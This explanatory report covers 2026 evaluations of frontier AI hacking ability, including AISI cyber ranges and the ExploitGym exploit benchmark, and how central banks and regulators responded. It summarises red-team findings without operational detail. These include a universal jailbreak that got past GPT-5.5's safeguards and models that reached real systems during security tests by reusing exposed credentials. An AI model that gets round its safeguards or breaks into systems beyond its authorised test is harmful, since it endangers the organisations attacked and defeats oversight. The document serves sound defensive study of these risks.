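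The FPC's fourth subject was the outside cyber threat. It expected AI to help criminals write more personal messages, impersonate people with deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) and attack on a larger scale. It also expected them to attack AI systems themselves, by corrupting the data that developers train them on or by tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing secrets. If many large firms installed AI models with the same weakness, an attacker might exploit it at all of them. That shared weakness would come from AI that the banks had chosen to adopt, whereas the warnings of 2026 concerned ordinary software, some of it decades old, which banks run whether or not they use AI.

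### Early attempts to join the two subjects

In March 2024 the US Treasury published a report on AI and cyber security in finance, based on interviews with financial and technology companies. Some of those companies thought that AI would at first give attackers the "upper hand", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Treasury Urges Financial Sector to Address AI Cybersecurity Threats*. The Treasury expected attackers to use AI to deceive staff, write malicious code, spread disinformation and find vulnerabilities.

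Two months later, economists and security specialists at the Bank for International Settlements published *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a survey of cyber security experts at major central banks. It found that most of the central banks were already using generative AI for cyber security or planned to, because they thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The experts expected it to help them detect threats and respond faster. They feared that criminals would use it for social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access or money, and that confidential data would leak. The experts were defenders judging tools they wanted to use, which may explain some of their optimism. Aldasoro was also the first author of the BIS economists' 2026 study of Mythos.

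In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to the more than 3,000 firms it regulates about cyber risks from AI. The letter explained how firms should apply the department's existing cyber rules to AI and, as Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024) noted, added no requirements. The department was most concerned about deception. Kramer Levin's *NY Department of Financial Services Releases AI Cybersecurity Guidance* repeated the department's example of a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid out $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake.

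The New York letter also warned that AI could scan large amounts of information and "identify and exploit vulnerabilities" faster, according to Byte Back's *NYDFS issues guidance to mitigate AI cybersecurity risks* (2024). Global Relay's *NYDFS publishes industry letter on cybersecurity risk arising from AI* describes this threat in terms of the "potency, scale, and speed of existing types of cyberattacks". When the department wrote to firms about frontier AI in May 2026, it applied almost the same words to "identifying vulnerabilities and exploits", Orrick (2026) reported.

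The last of these early attempts came from the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors. Its statement is dated September 2025, the month Anthropic noticed the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude. The group encouraged governments to monitor AI, including agentic AI (systems that can act on their own), and presented it as the latest in a "continuum" of developments. It expected AI to amplify existing risks, for example through AI-written phishing emails, according to A&O Shearman's *G7 Cyber Expert Group issues statement on AI and cybersecurity* (2025). The statement aimed to raise awareness and set no guidance or supervisory expectations, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Managing AI related cyber risks* (2025) notes.

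At least 18 months before Mythos, the US Treasury and the New York regulator had both mentioned AI finding software flaws. They seem to have had in mind an attacker who uses AI to search a firm's systems for weaknesses more quickly. Neither appears to have expected a model to find thousands of zero-days on its own, or to have asked whether banks could install the resulting patches in time.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had just found that state hackers gained little from their models, while deepfake fraud was already costing companies money. It became harder to defend in November 2024, about two weeks after the New York letter, when Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into a vast number of other products. The Bank of England's paper came out five months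 later, and its chapter on cyber threats does not discuss AI finding unknown flaws.

### The dispute over "wait and see"

The Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs who scrutinise the finance ministry and the financial regulators, opened an inquiry into AI in February 2025. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to harm. The committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct, to run stress tests designed for AI. These would cover market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical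 third parties" by the end of 2026, so that financial regulators could oversee the services they sell to banks.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She described extensive work, including surveys of firms, meetings with their risk officers and a consortium with the industry. The Bank and its foreign counterparts were simulating markets to learn when AI trading agents would herd and whether changing the goals traders give them could prevent it. She agreed that stress tests were useful and wrote that the Bank was building AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests. An industry taskforce the Bank supported had already published two scenarios in which attackers used new AI technologies. The Bank was also working with AISI, the government body that tests AI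 models, on the risks from frontier AI agents.

This letter suggests that the Bank was active, but it judged the danger mainly by how much AI financial firms had adopted. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that would present systemic risk. They were not yet relying on it for lending decisions or core trading, partly because they found it too unpredictable. The committee expected this to change, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. Cyber risk was one of the four subjects it reviewed, yet the published discussion is almost entirely about what firms were doing with AI. A bank that is cautious about adopting AI is just as exposed to an attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in its file-transfer program.

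The committee had largely overlooked this too. The Bank would have learned little from the stress test it wanted, which was built around automated trading, about how many urgent patches a bank can install in a week. Its demand that suppliers be designated was more relevant, because designation would have given regulators some power over the companies that build the models. But the regime deals with what happens to banks when a supplier's service fails, and someone could still use a model that works as intended to attack a bank that had never bought it.

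Breeden's letter is dated 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Parliament published it on 16 April, nine days after the announcement. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle" to some extent, but she had lost patience with the finance ministry. "I simply cannot understand why this is taking so long", she said of the powers over critical suppliers, as quoted in The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The ministry expected to make its first designations later in the year and would not say which companies it was considering.

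## How did security researchers and cyber agencies test the labs' claims, and what did they find?

AISI, the British government body that tests AI models, had access to Mythos and published its own results in April 2026. In May a university-led group published a large test of how well models can write exploits. By December, eight months of data on software fixes and attacks were available. The tests largely confirmed that the models had become much better at hacking. It was harder to show that this had made anyone less safe, because the number of flaws that companies fixed rose months before officials saw more attacks.

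### Short tasks and simulated break-ins

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, building harder tests as the models improve. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had 95 short capture-the-flag tasks in the spring of 2026. They cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the lowest as suitable for someone with a technical background who knows little about security, and the highest as suitable for experts with at least ten years' experience. Two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

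No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. When AISI later compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mythos scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Digital Watch reported. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. The gap between the top two is too small to rank them, but OpenAI had reached the same level within weeks, so the jump was not unique to Anthropic. AISI suspected that hacking ability was a by-product of general progress in reasoning, programming and working without help. If so, other labs' models would probably acquire it too.

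Each of these tasks tests one skill, but an intruder has to complete many steps in sequence. To test that, AISI built "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. AISI reported that Mythos was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office technology, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment.

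Other accounts of these tests give different numbers of completions. AISI kept testing, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Mythos results from a newer version of the model.

| AISI's report | Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report on Mythos | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| First report on GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
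| Later report on the pace of progress | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Later report on the pace of progress | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5's move from two successes to three means very little, and even Mythos's rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version of Mythos was probably stronger, though, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The exact rate matters less to a defender than whether a model can finish at all, since an attacker can run it again. An attacker can also let it run for longer. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the best models were still making progress.

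### Turning a known flaw into an attack

The April figures suggested that Mythos had advanced most in writing exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on 898 real flaws that software makers already knew about. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and 193 in the Linux kernel. Academics designed the test, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google arranged access to their models and commented on the design, and some of the companies' staff were co-authors. The Mythos results came from work with Anthropic. ExploitGym is therefore less independent than AISI's tests, although other researchers can rerun it.

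Each model received a program, a description of one flaw and an input that triggered it. The model had two hours to write an exploit that ran code without permission, and had to retrieve a secret to prove that the exploit worked. A second AI system then judged whether the model had used the intended flaw or an easier one nearby. Human experts also judged a sample of 58 cases. One of the two AI judges agreed with them in all 58, and the other in 56.

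Mythos exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only in February, came next with 15, so Anthropic does seem to have been right about a sudden jump. Mythos's success rate of 17% was far below the 72.4% that DataNorth had reported in April, but the two percentages come from different sets of flaws, and some of those in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit. Neither percentage is a good guide to how many of the flaws in a bank's software a model could turn into attacks.

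Wang and colleagues obtained these main results with protections switched off that modern systems commonly use to make exploits harder. When they repeated the successful cases with the protections on, Mythos still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21, about 5% and 2% of the full set. Those figures are closer to what an attacker would face, but they may be too low. Mythos kept finding more exploits when it had six hours instead of two, and the scores exclude attacks that worked through a flaw other than the one assigned, which would be just as useful to a criminal. Counting those attacks, Mythos retrieved the secret 226 times with the protections off, and GPT-5.5 did so 210 times. The test also left out Windows, iPhones and Android phones, and because it gave the models the flaws, it was not designed to measure how well they find them.

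Both labs had lifted their safety filters for approved research. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and in most cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. But these were plain requests that did not try to deceive the filters. Digital Watch reported that when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards separately, experts found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

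Later models did much better. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, though OpenAI may have used different settings. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

### How fast are the models improving?

AISI has also tried to measure the pace of progress. It estimates how long each of its short tasks would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models. Three months earlier, it had put the doubling time at eight months. The newer estimate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, compared with less than threefold under the earlier one.

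The exact number was uncertain. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer. The trend line was also based on few models, although leaving out any one of them kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend had predicted. AISI could not measure by how much, because Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time and GPT-5.5 nearly did.

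Other groups found similar doubling times. AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals, got 5.7 months for the period since 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but all three groups measure progress against the time humans take, so they could all be wrong in the same way if that is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. None of them measured progress against a defended company.

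The labs' restrictions may keep such abilities from criminals only until open-weight models catch up, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI found that the best one it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jump in April, and AISI warned that it could not predict from these results whether open-weight developers would repeat that jump as quickly. If they did, defenders would have until roughly the end of 2026 before everyone could get a model like Mythos.

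### Were the test networks too easy?

Sceptics had good objections to the spring results, and AISI raised two of them itself. Its ranges had no active defenders, human or automated, to notice an intruder and respond, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The networks were also weaker than those of many real firms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

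The other objection was that most attackers get in through flaws that already have a patch, or with weak or stolen passwords, so a machine that can discover new flaws may add little to what they can already do. The labs' own accidents lend this some support. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. But a model that can carry out ordinary attacks cheaply and without supervision is also dangerous, because it can try them on many organisations.

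Irregular, one of the companies that had helped AISI with its tasks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% on evasion, one percentage point more than OpenAI's previous model. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. If evasion here means avoiding detection, as it usually does in security, the models had made the least progress on the skill that AISI's early ranges did not test.

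AISI responded to the objection about weak targets with a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, helped review its security. The network has separate parts for the office, systems management and research, and a model has to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI had planted a way into earlier ranges, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI did not deliberately leave one in this range.

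On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Without help, the models formed theories about the systems, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

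*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. It had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A network configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The mistake probably made the task easier, though GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range was still hard.

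The lack of defenders matters more. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack. The median time was more than 15 hours, so a company that watches its network around the clock would have had a long time to notice something odd. Real networks also differ in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Unlike most organisations, Zero Energy did not use cloud services, but it also had no careless users or old systems overdue for replacement.

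Zero Energy therefore largely answers the objection that the models could only beat badly secured networks, but not the objection about active defenders. It also seems to conflict with Irregular's finding, because GPT-6 Astra beat a network that AISI considered hardened. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations set different tasks and meant different things by "hardened", and that AISI's runs with that model were long. AISI considered its results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical.

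### What happened outside the laboratory

If models make hacking much easier, there should be more known flaws, more fixes and eventually more break-ins. The BIS economists' count of critical flaws almost doubled after 1 April 2026, to nearly 20 a day. But it had already risen from about seven a day to about ten before Mythos, so frontier models cannot be the only cause. The count also doesn't show whether attackers had found the same flaws, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once users have installed the patch.

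Firefox's developers fixed about six times as many security flaws as before when they began searching the browser's code with AI models, including Mythos. This is better evidence that AI caused the increase, because the growth of the software industry cannot explain a rise within one product. Still, a count of fixes does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited, or how many are left. The rise probably means both that Firefox is becoming safer and that it had been less safe than people thought.

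Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, planned to tell an audience on 3 November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel's developers had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This was the sceptics' best evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because spies and careful criminals try to keep their break-ins secret, and a victim may not notice for months.

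The security company Gambit Security reported that an attacker used Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and January 2026 and stole about 150 gigabytes of data. Some of the agencies disputed that they had been breached. The attacker did not need Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet announced, so the case fits AISI's view that weakly defended organisations were the most exposed. The case does not show how common such attacks are, or whether the attacker would have failed without AI.

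The flaws found in PHP in October were closer to what the labs had feared. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write exploits before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. *Cybersecurity awareness will continue until it improves* (todb, 2026), from the security software company runZero, counted the episode among that month's "black swan" events.

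By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The lack of reported mass attacks could mean that the alarm was false or, equally, that the emergency response worked, and five days is a short time to judge. The episode shows that AI can help to find a serious flaw in software that a large part of the internet uses, and that website operators then have only days to react.

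According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers used software that security testers had written to let AI agents carry out attacks, and ran it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One such program was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission. The NCSC also noted that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

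The NCSC's observation depends on victims reporting incidents and investigators recognising the use of AI, so some of the rise could come from people paying more attention. If the observation is accurate, it supports the sceptics' view of how attackers get in, but undermines the conclusion some of them drew, that AI is a minor concern because the weaknesses are familiar. An organisation with an old, unpatched server may have escaped attack for years because no skilled attacker had time for it, but it is much less likely to escape if an attempt takes almost no effort.

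### How cyber agencies turned the results into advice

AISI's first report on Mythos ended with familiar advice to install updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep good logs. This advice followed from the finding that Mythos could beat badly defended networks, and it would have been sensible even if the labs had exaggerated. By the time AISI reported on GPT-5.5, the British government was also preparing organisations for a possible "vulnerability patch wave", a flood of fixes that the ESRB would also warn about in June.

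On 22 June, the cyber agency heads of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, addressed company boards and executives in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They gave no test scores and named no model or company.

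They recommended five practical actions:

- Disconnect systems from the internet, or isolate them, where they do not need to be exposed.
- Install patches faster, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.
- Deal with old systems whose makers no longer support them.
- Limit who can use critical systems, and check permissions regularly.
- Rehearse for incidents on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

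The agencies acknowledged that these actions were "not new", but called them urgent. They also wanted organisations to use AI to find flaws earlier and spot unusual behaviour. Unlike AISI, which had written about tasks and steps, the agencies wrote about "core business risk" and "market confidence", terms a bank director could understand without knowing what a cyber range was. They warned that a badly handled breach could become a major operational and financial crisis. But the agencies did not say in the statement how strong the evidence was, or that in June it still came largely from networks without defenders.

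The NCSC became more pessimistic during the autumn. Martin reported that in September Dave Chismon, one of its senior technologists, argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could, so AI-assisted attacks would probably increase. Attackers have little reason to care what an AI agent breaks on someone else's network, but a company that lets an agent reconfigure its own payment system suffers the consequences of any mistakes.

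In November, Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He attributed the danger to old flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long, not to new methods of attack. The agency blamed "tech on the cheap" and expected AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). It was more measured in its annual review, judging that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

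The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It wanted organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Organisations can reduce their exposure before anyone discovers a flaw, but patching within hours is much harder for a bank that has to test each patch first.

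## How did the warning reach finance ministries and central banks in spring 2026?

Finance officials began to act on Mythos before anyone outside Anthropic had published a test of it. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned the chiefs of several large American banks about it. AISI's first evaluation came out six days later. By then the Canadian authorities had also met their banks, and in May the subject appeared in a G7 communiqué. Most of these conversations were private, so parts of this account depend on anonymous sources.

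### A leak and a fall in share prices

News of Anthropic's Mythos model first got out by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model in a publicly searchable data store. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public by default, and the store held close to 3,000 unpublished files. Two security researchers, one at LayerX Security and one at the University of Cambridge, found and reviewed the material. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store to the public after Fortune contacted it, and confirmed that it was testing the model.

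The draft already contained much of the April warning, including the plan to give defenders a head start. Anthropic described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected a wave of similar models to outpace defenders. None of the passages Fortune quoted from the draft concerned the financial system.

Investors reacted the next day by selling shares in security companies. By 15:15 GMT on 27 March, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had fallen by between 5% and 6%, Netskope by 6.3% and Tenable by 8.3%, ShareCompare (2026) reported. But analysts at the bank Berenberg expected only incremental advances and pointed out that Claude could already look for flaws in code.

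Security shares fell again when Anthropic announced the model. To separate this fall from the general movement of the market, Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS estimated how each share had moved with the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 between 2 December and 20 March, before the leak. They then counted only the part of the fall that this relationship did not explain. They started counting on the eve of the announcement, so their result excludes the shares' losses in March.

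They offered two interpretations. The usual one was that investors expected the new models to make existing security products obsolete. The more benign one was that companies would use the models to defend themselves and buy less outside protection. Security companies would lose sales in both cases, so their share prices cannot show which interpretation is right. The fall does suggest that investors took Anthropic's claims seriously when they had little other information, but it is poor evidence that they expected attacks on banks, let alone a financial crisis.

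### The meeting at the US Treasury

Anthropic says it talked to the US government about Mythos before announcing the model. A source close to the matter told Reuters that the company had approached senior officials on its own initiative and had also briefed "key industry stakeholders", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Reuters did not identify the officials, so it is unclear whether any were from the Treasury.

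On Tuesday 7 April Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the bank chiefs at the Treasury's headquarters. Many of them were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, and the invitations went out at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named five of them:

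- Jane Fraser of Citigroup
- Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley
- Brian Moynihan of Bank of America
- Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo
- David Solomon of Goldman Sachs

Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the one bank that was a launch partner in Glasswing, could not attend.

The names came from anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News after Bloomberg broke the story on Thursday 9 April. Hassett said that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers to make sure they were aware of them. According to the anonymous sources, the officials also wanted to be sure that the banks were taking precautions. The Fed declined to comment. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported that the officials showed the bankers any test results or gave them any orders.

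Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about systemic risk rather than the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic. The administration was fighting the company in court after the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, so a warning from Bessent alone might have looked like part of that dispute. Powell ran an independent central bank and had no part in it. Regulators also classed every invited bank as systemically important. Even so, Powell's presence is weak evidence of how worried the officials were, because the Fed supervises these banks and its chair would have been an obvious choice even for a more routine discussion of cyber security.

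Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restricted release as its own decision. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have agreed to something it already planned to do, but Hassett's gives the government a larger role.

### From Washington to other capitals

On Friday 10 April, the day after Bloomberg's report, Canada's finance ministry and central bank met executives from the country's banks. A ministry spokesperson confirmed the meeting to Reuters and said Mythos was one of the topics in a discussion of cyber security. The Bank of Canada's financial sector resiliency group, which includes the finance ministry and the major banks, held the meeting, according to CFJC Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos shows need to ‘come to grips’ with AI risks* (2026). BNN Bloomberg (2026) described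 its purpose more narrowly, as discussing the risks Mythos posed to the Canadian financial system. It isn't clear whether the authorities called the meeting because of Mythos or added the model to an existing agenda.

Bailey gave his first prominent warning on 14 April, at Columbia University in New York. He said events in the Gulf had seemed the most recent challenge until news came, he thought on the previous Friday, that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). His letter to the G20, dated 13 April, did not mention cyber attacks. He had probably settled its contents before the news arrived.

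"Last Friday" was 10 April, three days after the announcement and one day after Bloomberg's report. Bailey may have been speaking loosely, but if he remembered correctly, he learned of the danger, or at least recognised its importance, only after it was in the newspapers. AISI, which is part of Britain's technology ministry, had known about the model for longer. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos before its release. It is unclear how much AISI told the Bank of England before 7 April.

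Bailey told the Columbia audience that the issue was how far the model could find weaknesses that attackers could exploit. AISI had published its first answer to that question the day before. Retail Banker International, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Bank of England, the finance ministry and the Financial Conduct Authority were in urgent contact with the NCSC and were also talking to Britain's biggest banks.

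On 15 April Reuters reported that the ECB would question bankers at the banks it supervises about the risks of Mythos. The story, which Aldasoro and colleagues cite, relied on a single anonymous source. The banks could describe their own defences, but they probably had little to tell the ECB about the model. A source told S&P Global (2026) that euro area banks still had no access to it on 8 May.

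Asian and Australian authorities responded at about the same time. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory on 15 April about similar risks, without naming Mythos. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, told Bloomberg that it was working with the agency to protect banks and other critical services. It wanted banks to find and fix their weaknesses and install patches promptly. In South Korea, the financial regulator held an emergency session with industry groups, mostly to share what people knew, according to anonymous sources. Lee Won-tae, who chairs the security committee of the country's AI strategy council, said that "AI, not humans, holds the initiative in hacking". Australia's securities regulator expected firms to be "on the front foot every day". None of the officials quoted by Retail Banker International claimed to have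 seen the model.

### The spring meetings in Washington

The IMF and the World Bank held their spring meetings in Washington in the same week as Bailey's speech. Most of the ministers, central bankers and regulators had expected to talk about the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated their discussions, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Tiff Macklem, the Governor of the Bank of Canada, made it sound less dramatic, describing a fair amount of discussion on the sidelines. Macklem, who also chairs the FSB committee that monitors risks, said officials still had to judge how serious Mythos was compared with private credit and the energy crisis. Officials seem to have spent much of their time talking about Mythos while keeping the older subjects on the formal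 agenda.

Bailey called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us". Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head and Bessent's former chief of staff, expected the subject to be essential to the international agenda for the next few months. Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, praised Anthropic as a responsible company but saw no governance framework for such models. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his organisation was still "contemplating what is the right answer" but had already been hiring cyber specialists to supervise banks' technology suppliers.

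Some officials had much more information than others. Some US authorities were believed to have access to Mythos, and several American banks were testing it. European regulators and executives complained that they had not been kept informed. One European bank executive, who was still asking Anthropic to see the model, said the matter was obviously serious if the company's claims were true, but that it was "too early to know."

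Representatives of the FSB's members discussed the subject on Wednesday 15 April, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the board began collecting information from its members to share among them. Macklem wanted everybody to be "working with the right information". The officials were responding to what a model could apparently do, and Macklem said there was "no immediate cyber attack" and "no immediate crisis".

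### The G7 communiqué

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on 18 and 19 May. Jiji Press' *G7 Finance Chiefs Kick Off 2-Day Meeting in Paris* (2026) reports that their agenda included how to deal with AI-enabled attacks on financial systems. In their communiqué (G7, 2026), the ministers and governors announced that their Cyber Expert Group was mapping the cyber risks and opportunities of AI and would, "where appropriate", improve information sharing and identify best practices. They cited "the recent developments regarding frontier AI models" as the reason for this work, but named no model or company and set no deadline. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, gave Mythos as an example of those developments at her press conference, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

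The modest commitment appears in the twenty-first paragraph, on cyber security, which also covers the risks of quantum computing. A separate paragraph on AI covers the opportunities and risks of using it in finance and its effects on productivity and employment. The ministers still treated AI and hacking as separate topics, as financial authorities had before 2026, and they placed frontier models under hacking. After talks with Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea, the ministers and governors issued a second communiqué with the same date (G7, 2026). It covers the global economy and does not mention AI, although South Korea's regulator had held its emergency session a month earlier.

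The Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair the expert group, so it at least included people who had been involved from the start. In July, Bailey (2026) wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the group planned to "accelerate significantly and expand" its work on AI.

### Did Anthropic brief the FSB?

On 18 May, while the G7 ministers were meeting, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB on weaknesses Mythos had found in the global financial system. Bailey had requested the briefing for finance ministries and central banks among the board's members, according to Palyekar's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

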